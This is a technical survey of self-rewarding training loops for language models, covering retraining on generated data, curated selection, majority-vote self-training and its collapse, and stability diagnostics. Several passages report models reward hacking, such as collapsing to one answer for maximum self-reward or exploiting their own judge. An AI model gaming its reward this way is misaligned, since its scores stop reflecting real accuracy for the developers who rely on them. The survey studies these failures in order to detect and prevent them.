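Accuracy can also collapse when there are many ways to write the right answer. Suppose ten correct phrasings have probability 0.06 each, and a single wrong response has 0.40. The policy is right 60% of the time, but its most likely response is wrong. After one round with a power of 2 it is right 18% of the time, and after two rounds 0.5%. Meanwhile κ improves from 2.5 to 1.005. The margin and the confidence are well above zero from the start, so the theorem's assumptions on them hold throughout. A majority vote on final answers would avoid this failure, because the phrasings would count together.

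### Retraining a policy on its own responses

Other results cover policies that train directly on their own samples. In the simplest case, there is no reward. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proved that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples eventually loses all its spread. With 100 samples per round, the expected standard deviation shrinks by about 0.25% each time, which is hard to notice, but after 1,000 rounds only 8% remains. Using more samples per round slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

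Training can remain stable if every round includes real data. Bertrand and colleagues showed that, with unlimited samples, the model that best fits the real data is a fixed point for any mixture of real and generated data. Likewise, soft self-labels leave the linear reward model's supervised solution unchanged. The fixed point is locally stable if the first model is good enough and the proportion of generated data is small enough. Their proof required less than half as much generated data as real data. With finite samples, the errors from each round add up as in the earlier bound ε / (1 − q).

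Their 2023 image experiments roughly agree. Models that trained only on their own images deteriorated. When the training data also included real images, one type of image generator remained stable on the CIFAR-10 photo collection even with equal amounts of real and generated images. On a collection of faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) continues this work on preventing collapse, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* presents its contribution as the study of attention-based architectures, which most language models use.

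### Keeping the best of several responses

A reward enters this loop when someone selects which responses to keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop that draws K candidates, keeps one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and trains the next policy on the kept responses. For large K, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

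If one response scores 0.69 more than another, its odds relative to the other double every round. In a choice between the two, the probability of the higher-scoring response can rise from 10% to 99% in ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds are equivalent to training the original policy once with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Many rounds that each look cautious can therefore add up to training with almost no penalty. In the limit, the policy writes only the highest-reward responses that the starting policy could produce.

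Ferbach and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an image generator and a classifier for ten classes of object. When they rewarded images that the classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator moved towards making only aeroplanes. When they rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When each round used twice as many real images as selected ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

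Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the analysis to people who disagree with each other. In each round, a share α of the training data comes from a fixed reference, such as real data or the original policy, and the rest from the selected responses. They proved that the loop is a contraction with rate K(1 − α) if

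α > 1 − 1/K

The reference share must exceed 0.5 when people choose between two candidates, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

The factor K comes from matching the candidates drawn from two policies in pairs. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. One can draw the candidates so that each pair differs with probability d, so the chance that at least one of K pairs differs is at most K × d. If all the pairs match, the selector makes the same choice for both policies. The distributions of selected responses therefore differ by at most K × d, and mixing in the reference multiplies this bound by 1 − α.

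The threshold is sufficient, but Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below it. Their result for infinitely many candidates suggests that it is too strict, because any positive α is then enough if the starting policy sometimes writes top-scoring responses and some technical conditions hold. The threshold also seems too strict in a simple case with only two possible answers. If the selector always keeps the right answer when it appears, and the reference sometimes contains that answer, the loop has exactly one fixed point for any K and any positive α.

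The reference also protects against errors in the reward. Without it, if two responses score 1.00 and 0.99, the policy ends up writing only the first, and an error of slightly more than 0.005 in each score can reverse the outcome completely. Zhao and colleagues proved that with a large enough reference share, reward errors of at most η change the probability of any set of responses by at most

η × ρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α)

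With four candidates, this bound equals η at α = 0.8 and η/6 at α = 0.9. It also holds if the errors change from round to round, as they would if developers kept retraining the reward model, provided no error exceeds η.

### When the policy is also the selector

These selection results all assume an external selector with fixed preferences. If the policy itself selects from the candidates, the matching argument fails, because two policies can choose differently from the same candidates.

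In this example, K = 4 and α = 0.8, which satisfies the condition of Zhao and colleagues. The reference gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. The table shows where the right answer's probability settles.

| Right answer at the start | External selector that prefers the right answer | Policy selects its own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

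The external selector leads both policies to the same result. With self-selection, the result depends on which answer the policy initially rated as slightly more probable. The reference still limits the error, since every response keeps at least a share α of its reference probability, but it doesn't correct it. When α is above about 0.90, the self-selecting loop again has a single fixed point, and every starting policy ends up assigning the wrong answer a higher probability because the reference does.

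## What long runs of self-rewarded training have shown

Several groups have run this loop with language models that reward or label their own responses. They usually report gains from runs of two or three rounds, but in runs of several hundred updates the models usually improve at first and then fail. The theory explains part of this difference.

### Two or three rounds

In a 2024 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained only on human-written answers ranked pairs of responses the same way people did 65.1% of the time. Adding 1,630 examples of graded responses to the training data raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarded training raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the grading examples, which the researchers kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. The gains from self-rewarding are about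 as large as the sampling error expected with 541 test examples.

GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the model's responses over GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before self-rewarded training and 20.4% after two rounds. Over the same two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The responses also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain in GPT-4's judgments.

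The self-rewarding rounds used hard self-labels and no new human ones. Under these conditions, the single-pair analysis predicts that the model will grow more confident without correcting its wrong preferences. Two rounds are too few to test this prediction. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a four-round version with a control on response length. The judge's agreement with people did not improve over the four rounds, at 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%.

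In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran two self-rewarding rounds with smaller models of about seven billion parameters. To handle unreliable labels, they rank five responses with both the current model and the previous round's model, then measure how often the two rankings agree on a pair. If they agree on 80% of pairs, the label for each best-against-worst pair becomes 0.8 instead of 1. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five benchmarks of general knowledge and arithmetic.

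| Model and labels | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2, softened by agreement | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2, external labels | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3, softened by agreement | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, external labels | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 |

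Llama 2's accuracy fell by about one point in the first round of plain self-rewarding and eight in the second, whereas a loop that is settling would normally change less each round. Softer labels stopped the fall, as expected from the earlier analysis of sharpened labels, because a label of 0.8 stops changing the model's preference once that preference reaches 0.8. But softer labels raised accuracy only about one point above its starting level, while external labels raised it ten.

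Agreement between rounds also doesn't establish accuracy, because a model that made the same mistake in every round would get full agreement. With Llama 3, agreement under this method rose from 0.73 to 0.92, so the labels were becoming hard again. Under plain self-rewarding, agreement between successive models was as low as 0.39, below the 0.5 that two unrelated rankings would give. The single-pair analysis doesn't predict such reversals, but it holds the responses fixed, while these models wrote new ones each round.

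Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that alternating between labelling and training converges. Such an argument works if both steps lower the same loss, but sampling new responses every round changes the loss. Even where the argument applies, it does not show that the final labels are right.

### Hundreds of updates on majority votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) generated new labels for each update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 mathematics questions 32 times each, and the majority answer to each question became its label.

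Researchers trained on three sets of problems and tested on competition problems that were in none of them. With the 12,000 problems of MATH, or 919 older problems from the AIME competition, accuracy roughly doubled and matched the result of training on the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving with training on the true answers. More than two passes through MATH also ended in collapse.

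One pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 steps at 16 questions per step. Accuracy therefore peaked before the first pass ended, so the loop can fail even without repeated questions.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Its self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the base model both jumped just as its accuracy fell. As in the Co-rewarding experiments, giving every question the same answer earned the maximum reward.

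A model that always gave each question's most common answer would also earn the maximum reward. The KL penalty favours this better solution only slightly. Suppose the base model gives the template answer to a question with probability one in a million, and that question's most common answer with probability 0.6. Always giving the template answer then produces a KL divergence of at least 13.8, compared with at least 0.5 for always giving the common answer. Multiplied by the penalty strength of 0.001, the difference is about 0.013, while the reward for agreement is 1. The penalty was far too weak to determine which solution training reaches. That depends mostly on which is easier for the network to learn.

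### Five rewards and a missing plateau

The collapse also occurs with rewards other than majority votes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no true answers, and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers that agree | Slow decline |
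| Self-certainty | Next-word predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Short responses | Answers became too brief |
| Average log-probability per token | Predictable text | Repetition |
| Low average entropy per token | Predictable text | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has probability 0.9, a response of ten tokens is about 13,000 times as probable as one of a hundred, so rewarding total probability favors short responses. Averaging log-probability over tokens removes that bias but favors padding with predictable text. Adding 450 almost certain tokens (probability 0.999) to a 50-token response raises its average log-probability from −0.105 to −0.011, even if the addition is a single repeated phrase.

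Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest and did not collapse within a single pass through the data. When He, Zuo and colleagues combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

They offer a theorem to explain this. Under a KL penalty of strength β, an exact update on a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). They conclude that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 geometrically. These assumptions are slightly too weak, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1.

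More importantly, the theorem predicts that if every question keeps its original majority answer, accuracy rises to the base model's majority-vote score and then stays there, as in the earlier example that climbed from 54% to 70%. Accuracy can collapse only if the majority answers change, and the theorem assumes they don't. They can change because the model uses the same weights for every question. An update that makes one answer more likely on many questions can make it the majority answer on a few more, and training on those new labels makes it more likely still. The proof in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* doesn't rule out such a collapse either, because it bounds the policy's confidence, not its accuracy.

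Experiments on single questions match the theorem. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### What decides when a run collapses

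The number of different questions strongly affects whether training collapses. He, Zuo and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO questions. Majority voting stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512. Every run had 600 updates of 32 questions each, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference.

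Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that training on a small set effectively stops because all the responses to each question soon agree. Responses that agree earn the same reward, and the update vanishes because it depends on differences in reward. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses still differ. He, Zuo and colleagues add that small sets change the policy less overall. The policy's KL divergence from the base model was 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 questions and about twice that on 512.

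Training on a small set can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In another run, He, Zuo and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the base model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet accuracy improved on two outside competition sets. Learning the labelled answers cannot have caused that gain. Training probably made the model generally less likely to sample its less common answers, which helps wherever its most common answer is right. A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a loop's labels are accurate.

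Collapse comes sooner on harder questions. Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO on which the base model's votes agreed most, a selection that requires no true answers. The model trained on this subset for three passes without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on the true answers to the full set. This is consistent with the two-answer calculations, in which sharpening helps when the preferred answer is usually right. Strong agreement is a rough sign that it is.

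Training also stayed stable when the votes were taken once from the base model and never renewed, and accuracy was about the same as with renewed votes. In the Co-rewarding experiments, training with a fixed teacher was stable too, though a slowly updated teacher did somewhat better.

The starting model also matters. On the same data, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version already trained on example answers lasted longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by about step 200, but for a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of rewards were correct throughout.

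He, Zuo and colleagues used this collapse to test how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards were correct. With settings chosen to hasten the collapse, seven models reached that point after between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer gained more from training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The test is described as needing no true answers, which holds for the training, but checking whether a reward is correct requires knowing the answer. The sample is also small, with seven models from three families.

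### Three kinds of reward error

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured reward noise, the average gap between the given and the correct reward. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Ten responses give the same wrong answer, four give the right one and two give another wrong answer. A majority vote rewards the ten and not the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong and the reward noise is 0.875. If the ten had been right, the noise would have been zero. Whether a stronger majority makes the reward better or worse therefore depends on whether the majority's answer is right.

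The second measure, coupling, is 1 minus the average gap between the reward a response receives and the reward its own model's votes would have given it. It equals 1 whenever a single model rewards itself by vote. The third measure, skew, compares how often right answers go unrewarded with how often wrong ones are rewarded. If the batch also contains a question that all 16 responses get right, it has 20 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and errors unrelated to correctness would fall on them in that proportion. Instead, 4 right answers go unrewarded and 10 wrong ones are rewarded, so the errors fall disproportionately on wrong answers.

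To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic and corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Coupling strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong. Similarly, the self-label weight in the single-pair loop with hard labels magnifies whichever preference the model starts with.

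The proposed remedy, RLER, trains two policies and pools their answers as votes. If one policy gives a wrong answer six times and the right answer twice, and the other gives the right answer seven times and the same wrong answer once, the right answer wins by nine votes to seven. The reward for a response depends on whether its answer matches the pooled majority and on that answer's share of the votes. The match counts for more when the two policies are confident. When the majority is doubtful, RLER trains on fewer of the responses that support it. The two policies train on different questions so that they don't become too similar, and the developers merge them into one model at the end.

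The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, as averages in per cent over six competition and mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model's own written verdict | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the votes | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
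| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Every self-rewarding method lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right, even where it raised average accuracy. Sharpening has this effect because the model stops producing less likely answers that were sometimes right. RLER reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

The poor result for vote shares is consistent with the earlier finding that soft self-labels do no harm, because soft labels and soft rewards work differently. A model trained to match its own probability of 0.6 already does so, and the training doesn't change it. But a policy that receives a reward of 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for another learns to give the first more often, which increases that answer's share of the votes and therefore its reward.

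Tan and colleagues report that RLER improved smoothly as they increased the unlabelled data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples. If a sample means one response, the largest run covered 64,000 questions at 16 responses each, or about four passes through the DAPO dataset. This result is the best evidence so far that self-rewarded training can run for a long time without outside labels. However, pooling votes from two policies still adds no outside information. If both policies favour the same wrong answer by six votes to two, that answer wins the pooled vote by twelve to four.

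### Filtering the questions

Tan and colleagues locate the problem in the reward, but Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of training questions matters more. In their loop, a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, also writes the questions. It acts as a proposer that writes short Python programs and as a solver that predicts what they print. A filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same thing both times.

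The solver's reward is either based on whether its answer matches the real output or equal to the share of its 16 answers that agree. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, and failure is judged against either the real output or the output the proposer stated. Pu and colleagues ran each combination for up to 700 steps. They then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one integer value. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

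| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71 | 61 |
| Agreement | Real output | On | 67 | 63 |
| Agreement | Own stated output | On | 67 | 60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Real output | Own stated output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Agreement | Real output | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
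| Agreement | Own stated output | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

With the filter on, the solver learned under both rewards. With it off, every Python run failed, including those whose reward used the real output. The proposer had started writing programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine, so there was often no single right answer. In the artificial language, where every program has one correct output, solvers with a true reward stayed near their starting accuracy and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. A true reward can thus prevent collapse if every question has one answer.

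Using questions with one answer does not always prevent collapse, though. The majority-vote runs on DAPO collapsed even though its problems have known answers. Pu and colleagues' filtered runs may have lasted for other reasons. At eight questions per step, 700 steps cover only 5,600 questions, fewer than the 6,400 to 9,600 that Shafayat and colleagues' model had answered when it peaked. In the filtered run with both agreement and self-stated outputs, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the training pool by the end, so training mostly reused old questions, as the stable runs on small sets did. Majority votes may also usually be right when the task is to predict the output of a short program.

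The experiments show that a weak filter can cause accuracy to collapse. When the filter let through 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, but fell to 0.4% when it let through 40%. The average score on a broader set of tests didn't reflect this collapse and stayed slightly above its starting level.

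Pu and colleagues contrast this with a theorem for fixed questions, which predicts learning as long as a checker accepts valid items more often than invalid ones. A filter that admits all valid programs and 40% of the invalid ones easily meets that condition. But in a closed loop, the bad questions also change what the proposer writes next.

In one result that doesn't fit the rest, a run that used a strict filter until step 150 and then let through 5% of invalid programs reached only 48% at step 500, while a run with the strict filter throughout reached 69%. A run that let through 5% from the start ended at 67%. Letting invalid programs through later in training may do more harm, or single runs may vary a lot.

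More accurate information in one part of the training loop can speed up failure in another. When the solver trained on agreement without a filter, it collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer rewarded this way writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers come to agree more quickly.

### Judges with something to check

The filter brings in outside information by running programs. A judge can also stay more accurate if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He, Zuo and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The player has to search for a combination but can check one with a little arithmetic. Two small Qwen3 models wrote solutions, and their own yes-or-no verdicts on those solutions served as rewards.

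The share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, as the policy found ways to exploit its judge, but then recovered and stayed above one half. The number of puzzles solved kept rising and ended well above the number solved when the reward was average log-probability. Two policies that tend to produce different solutions should still agree on whether an expression equals 25, so in this respect the judge behaves like the external selector in the earlier example, which led both policies to the same result.

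The model still judges its own answers, and its skill at judging affects whether it learns. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

DeepSeekMath-V2 applies the idea to proofs, which are much harder to check than Countdown answers, and uses extra computation for the difficult checks. A program or formal proof checker takes this idea further, because training the policy can't change its verdicts. It can still reward the wrong thing if its tests are incomplete.

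### Why short and long runs disagree

The number of rounds is a poor measure of a run's length, because some developers renew the labels after thousands of examples and others after every update.

| Run | Times the model renewed its labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 2 | Slightly better judging |
| Wang and colleagues, plain, Llama 2 | 2 | Down nine points |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 400–600 by the peak | Collapse to one answer |
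| Shafayat and colleagues, votes from the base model | 0 | Stable |
| He, Zuo and colleagues, 32 questions | 600 | Stable |
| He, Zuo and colleagues, full DAPO, best settings | About 1,000 | Collapse |

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, errors could feed back into the labels twice, while in the majority-vote loops they could do so hundreds of times. The three-round experiments with confidence thresholds were similarly short, so their gains could have come from a loop that settles or from one that would later have failed.

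Length explains only part of the difference between runs, since the smaller Llama 2 declined after two renewals and the 32-question run remained stable through 600 renewals. The quality of the starting model's preferences probably explains much of the rest. Llama 3 answered far more questions correctly than Llama 2 before self-rewarding began, and it did not decline under the same procedure.

Outside information had the largest effect in the direct comparisons. After two rounds, Llama 2 scored 19 points higher with external labels than with its own. Among the Python runs that rewarded agreement, those with the filter succeeded and those without it failed. Most of these self-rewarding runs gave human labels no weight once training began, so, as in the single-pair loop, the labels could not correct a shared mistake. Small question sets and frozen votes can stop such a mistake from spreading,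 but they do not remove it from the model.

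## Checking a run and deciding when to stop

A developer can catch many of these failures while the loop is still running. The model's own scores show whether the loop is settling, but the developer needs human labels kept out of training to tell whether it is settling on a good model.

### Estimating the rate from score changes

The developer sets aside a few hundred pairs of responses before the first round and scores them after every round. The size of a round's change is the root mean square difference between the pairs' new score gaps and their old ones.

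Suppose three successive rounds change the gaps by 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256. Each change is 0.8 times the previous one, which suggests q = 0.8. If the pattern continues, the remaining changes add up to

last change × q / (1 − q) = 0.256 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1.02

The three rounds covered 0.98, so the model is not yet halfway through these changes. It needs another 14 rounds to bring the remaining distance below 0.05. The estimate depends heavily on q. If q were 0.9 and the last change were the same, the remaining distance would be 2.3.

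Training noise pushes the estimated rate towards 1. If random variation contributes 0.2 to each change, its square adds to the square of the true change, and the developer measures 0.447, 0.377 and 0.325. The latest ratio is then 0.86, and the estimated remaining distance is 2.0, about twice the true distance.

Retraining twice on the same labels with different random seeds shows how large the noise is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea in a null test that compares two samples of one model, where any difference must be noise. In a linear loop with a rate between 0 and 1, noise adds an amount to each squared change that is between half and all of the squared difference between two models retrained on the same labels. Once the changes have fallen to that level, they give no more information about the rate.

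At that point, a settled loop and a drifting one look alike from one round to the next. With noise of 0.1 per round, successive rounds differ by about 0.10 whether q is 0.9 (settled) or 1 (drifting). Rounds 100 apart differ by about 0.32 in the settled loop and 1.0 in the drifting one, so the developer should compare distant rounds too.

Fast convergence in one direction can also mask slow convergence in another. Suppose the error starts at 1.0 in a direction where each round multiplies it by 0.5, and at 0.1 in a direction where each round multiplies it by 0.99. After five rounds, the changes between rounds are still shrinking by about half each time, which suggests a remaining error of 0.03, but the true error is 0.10. Separate estimates for different kinds of response make slow directions easier to find.

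Rescaling can completely hide changes in the scores. In the two-step example, the scores are w and 2w. If the developer divides them by their spread in every round, they stay the same even if w grows by 10% per round. Preference probabilities can partly hide changes too, because a gap that widens from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. The raw gaps are therefore worth recording as well as the probabilities, and so is the average score, which shows drift in the overall level.

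### Starting the loop twice

A more direct test for contraction is to do two runs on the same data from different initial models. At q = 0.8, models that start 1.0 apart are at most 0.11 apart after ten rounds. If both runs use the same random seeds, much of the noise affects them equally and cancels, so the shrinking distance between them gives a cleaner estimate of q. With different seeds, the models stay some distance apart, about 0.32 when the noise is 0.1 per round and q = 0.9.

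Runs from two starting models can converge even when the loop is not a contraction. In the hard-label loop on a single pair, with p = 0.6 and α = 0.2, starts of 0.55 and 0.70 both lead to 0.92. Only starts on opposite sides of 0.5 lead to different values. A useful second start is a model with a plausible fault, such as one trained to reward long answers.

If the runs still differ by more than noise explains, the human labels either do not determine the result or do so too slowly to matter. The pairs on which the two final models disagree most are good candidates for new human labels.

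*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows that when a policy trains on agreement among its own answers, its starting probabilities can determine the outcome. The paper models a single question with n possible answers. Each answer's reward is its current probability, and a term of strength c pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. When c is below 1/n, only policies with one leading answer are stable. When c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every policy ends with equal probabilities.

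For ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. At c = 0.2, a policy that starts with 20% on its leading answer and the rest spread evenly returns to equal probabilities, while one that starts with 30% ends with 76% on that answer. Hwang and Hwang saw the same dependence on the starting policy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answering ten-option questions. Some settings preserved variety when the policy started with varied answers but did not restore it when the policy had already collapsed.

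Runs that merge can still be useless. This happens above the upper limit, where the policy no longer favours any answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a pull which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it cannot correct a wrong majority.

### The self-excitation eigenvalue

When labels come from later steps, the developer can look for divergence before the scores grow. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) derives a test from how training on one input changes the scores of others.

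An input's gradient lists how much its score changes when each weight changes slightly. The inner product of two inputs' gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on one input changes the other's score.

Let X be the training steps, X* the later steps that supply their labels, and u the list of errors, each a score minus its label. G(X, X) contains the similarities among the training steps, and G(X*, X) those between the later steps and the training steps. A gradient step with a small learning rate η changes the training scores by −η × G(X, X) × u and the later scores by −η × G(X*, X) × u. The labels contain γ times the later scores, so they move as well. Subtracting the change in the labels from the change in the scores gives

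next u = (I + ηA) × u, where A = γ × G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

If an eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, some pattern of errors grows, because training moves the labels away faster than the scores approach them. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation and measure it by the largest eigenvalue.

In the two-step model trained only on early steps, the gradients are 1 at the early step and 2 at the late one, so

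A = 2γ − 1

This is positive when γ is above one half, the limit found earlier for this model. For any linear model, the nonzero eigenvalues of A are the negatives of those of C − γK, if both use the same weighting of the training steps. The test then matches the exact condition for one gradient step per relabelling.

This check does not cover a complete refit. In the earlier variation with features of −1 and 2, A is −2.9 at γ = 0.95, yet full refits diverge. A developer who freezes the labels for many steps has to check the refit separately.

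Soft labels on the same inputs always pass the test under squared error. If each label is α times a human label plus 1 − α times the model's own score, the matrix becomes

A = −α × G(X, X)

A matrix of inner products has no negative eigenvalues, so A has no positive ones. A can have a zero eigenvalue, in which case the loop can drift in the corresponding direction. If the self-labels are the model's scores scaled up by a factor s, A becomes ((1 − α)s − 1) × G(X, X), which can have positive eigenvalues only when α is below 1 − 1/s, the same limit as for sharpened labels on a single pair.

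### How well the eigenvalue predicts divergence

Yue and colleagues tested the measure on simulated robot-control tasks with fixed datasets. Across different values of γ, the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose scores eventually passed a million. Within a run, the scores stayed stable until the eigenvalue rose sharply.

One prediction concerned a much smaller problem, with 100 training examples, a two-layer network and no rewards, so every correct score was zero. In such a network, growing weights also enlarge the gradients, so the errors grow faster than exponentially. The theory predicts that the reciprocal of the error's size falls linearly and that training breaks down when this reciprocal reaches zero. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network's values became undefined at that step. This confirms the predicted form of the growth, but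 the estimate of step 605 came from extrapolating a run that was already diverging, not from computing the eigenvalue in advance.

Many developers use Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Yue and colleagues predict that when a run diverges under Adam, the overall size of the weights grows linearly with time, and the scores grow as a power of time, with the number of layers as the exponent. In their three-layer networks, the scores grew cubically, as predicted. Recording the size of the weights takes almost no compute, and steady growth in it is a reason to look more closely at the run.

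*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) includes Adam's averaging and scaling in the matrix. With the gradients, the scaling and the choice of later actions held fixed, the errors shrink to zero if and only if every eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix has absolute value below 1. In one of the paper's control tasks, the largest absolute value stayed below 1 and the loss remained bounded, while in another it rose above 1 and the loss exploded. Because Adam's scaling changes the similarities, a model can pass the test for plain gradient steps and fail this one.

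### Why layer normalisation helped

Layer normalisation rescales the values in a network layer to a fixed average and spread for each input. Yue and colleagues found that, without it, training a small network at one point could change its score at a distant point about 4.5 times as much as at the training point. If the distant point supplies the label, the label then moves more than the score being trained, and the gap between them grows. With layer normalisation, the effect was greatest at the training point and fell with distance.

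In control experiments by Yue and colleagues, layer normalisation kept the eigenvalue low and the scores stable. Normalising the weights also helped, but dropout and weight decay (a ridge-like penalty) did not, and with batch normalisation the eigenvalue rose later in training. Layer normalisation helped most when they kept only a random 1% of the recorded transitions, which broke up the trajectories. It then raised one method's total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300, but it made little difference with the full data. They note that complete trajectories suppress divergence, much as training on whole solutions does for a reward model.

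*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) explains part of the effect through the lengths of the gradients. If all gradients have the same length, training on one input can't change another input's score more than its own. This rules out divergence when there is a single training example, but not when there are many. Suppose ten training steps have similarity 1 with themselves, 0.25 with each other and 0.5 with a later step whose score is used to label all ten. At γ = 0.95, training on all ten together moves their shared label by 4.75 for every 3.25 that it moves their scores, so A has an eigenvalue of 1.5.

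*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that layer normalisation and a penalty on the weights can together limit the terms that destabilise training. Most reward models inherit some form of normalisation from the language model they are built on, so they may already have much of this protection.

### Computing it for a large reward model

One gradient for a reward model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the gradients for 1,000 training steps and 1,000 later steps would take 32 terabytes. If the developer trains only a small adapter with 20 million weights, the total falls to 80 gigabytes.

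The developer can multiply A by a list of numbers without storing A. This involves computing one combined gradient for the training steps, moving the weights slightly along it, and recording how all the scores change. Standard methods find the leading eigenvalues by repeating these products, each of which takes several passes through the sample.

No one appears to have published this eigenvalue for a large reward model, though the methods needed to compute it exist. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared gradient similarities in two eight-billion-parameter language models during adapter training. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses an approximation from the output layer that takes less compute. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) separates the similarity into a part from the final features and a part from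 changes in the network beneath them. A calculation on the scoring layer alone would miss the second part.

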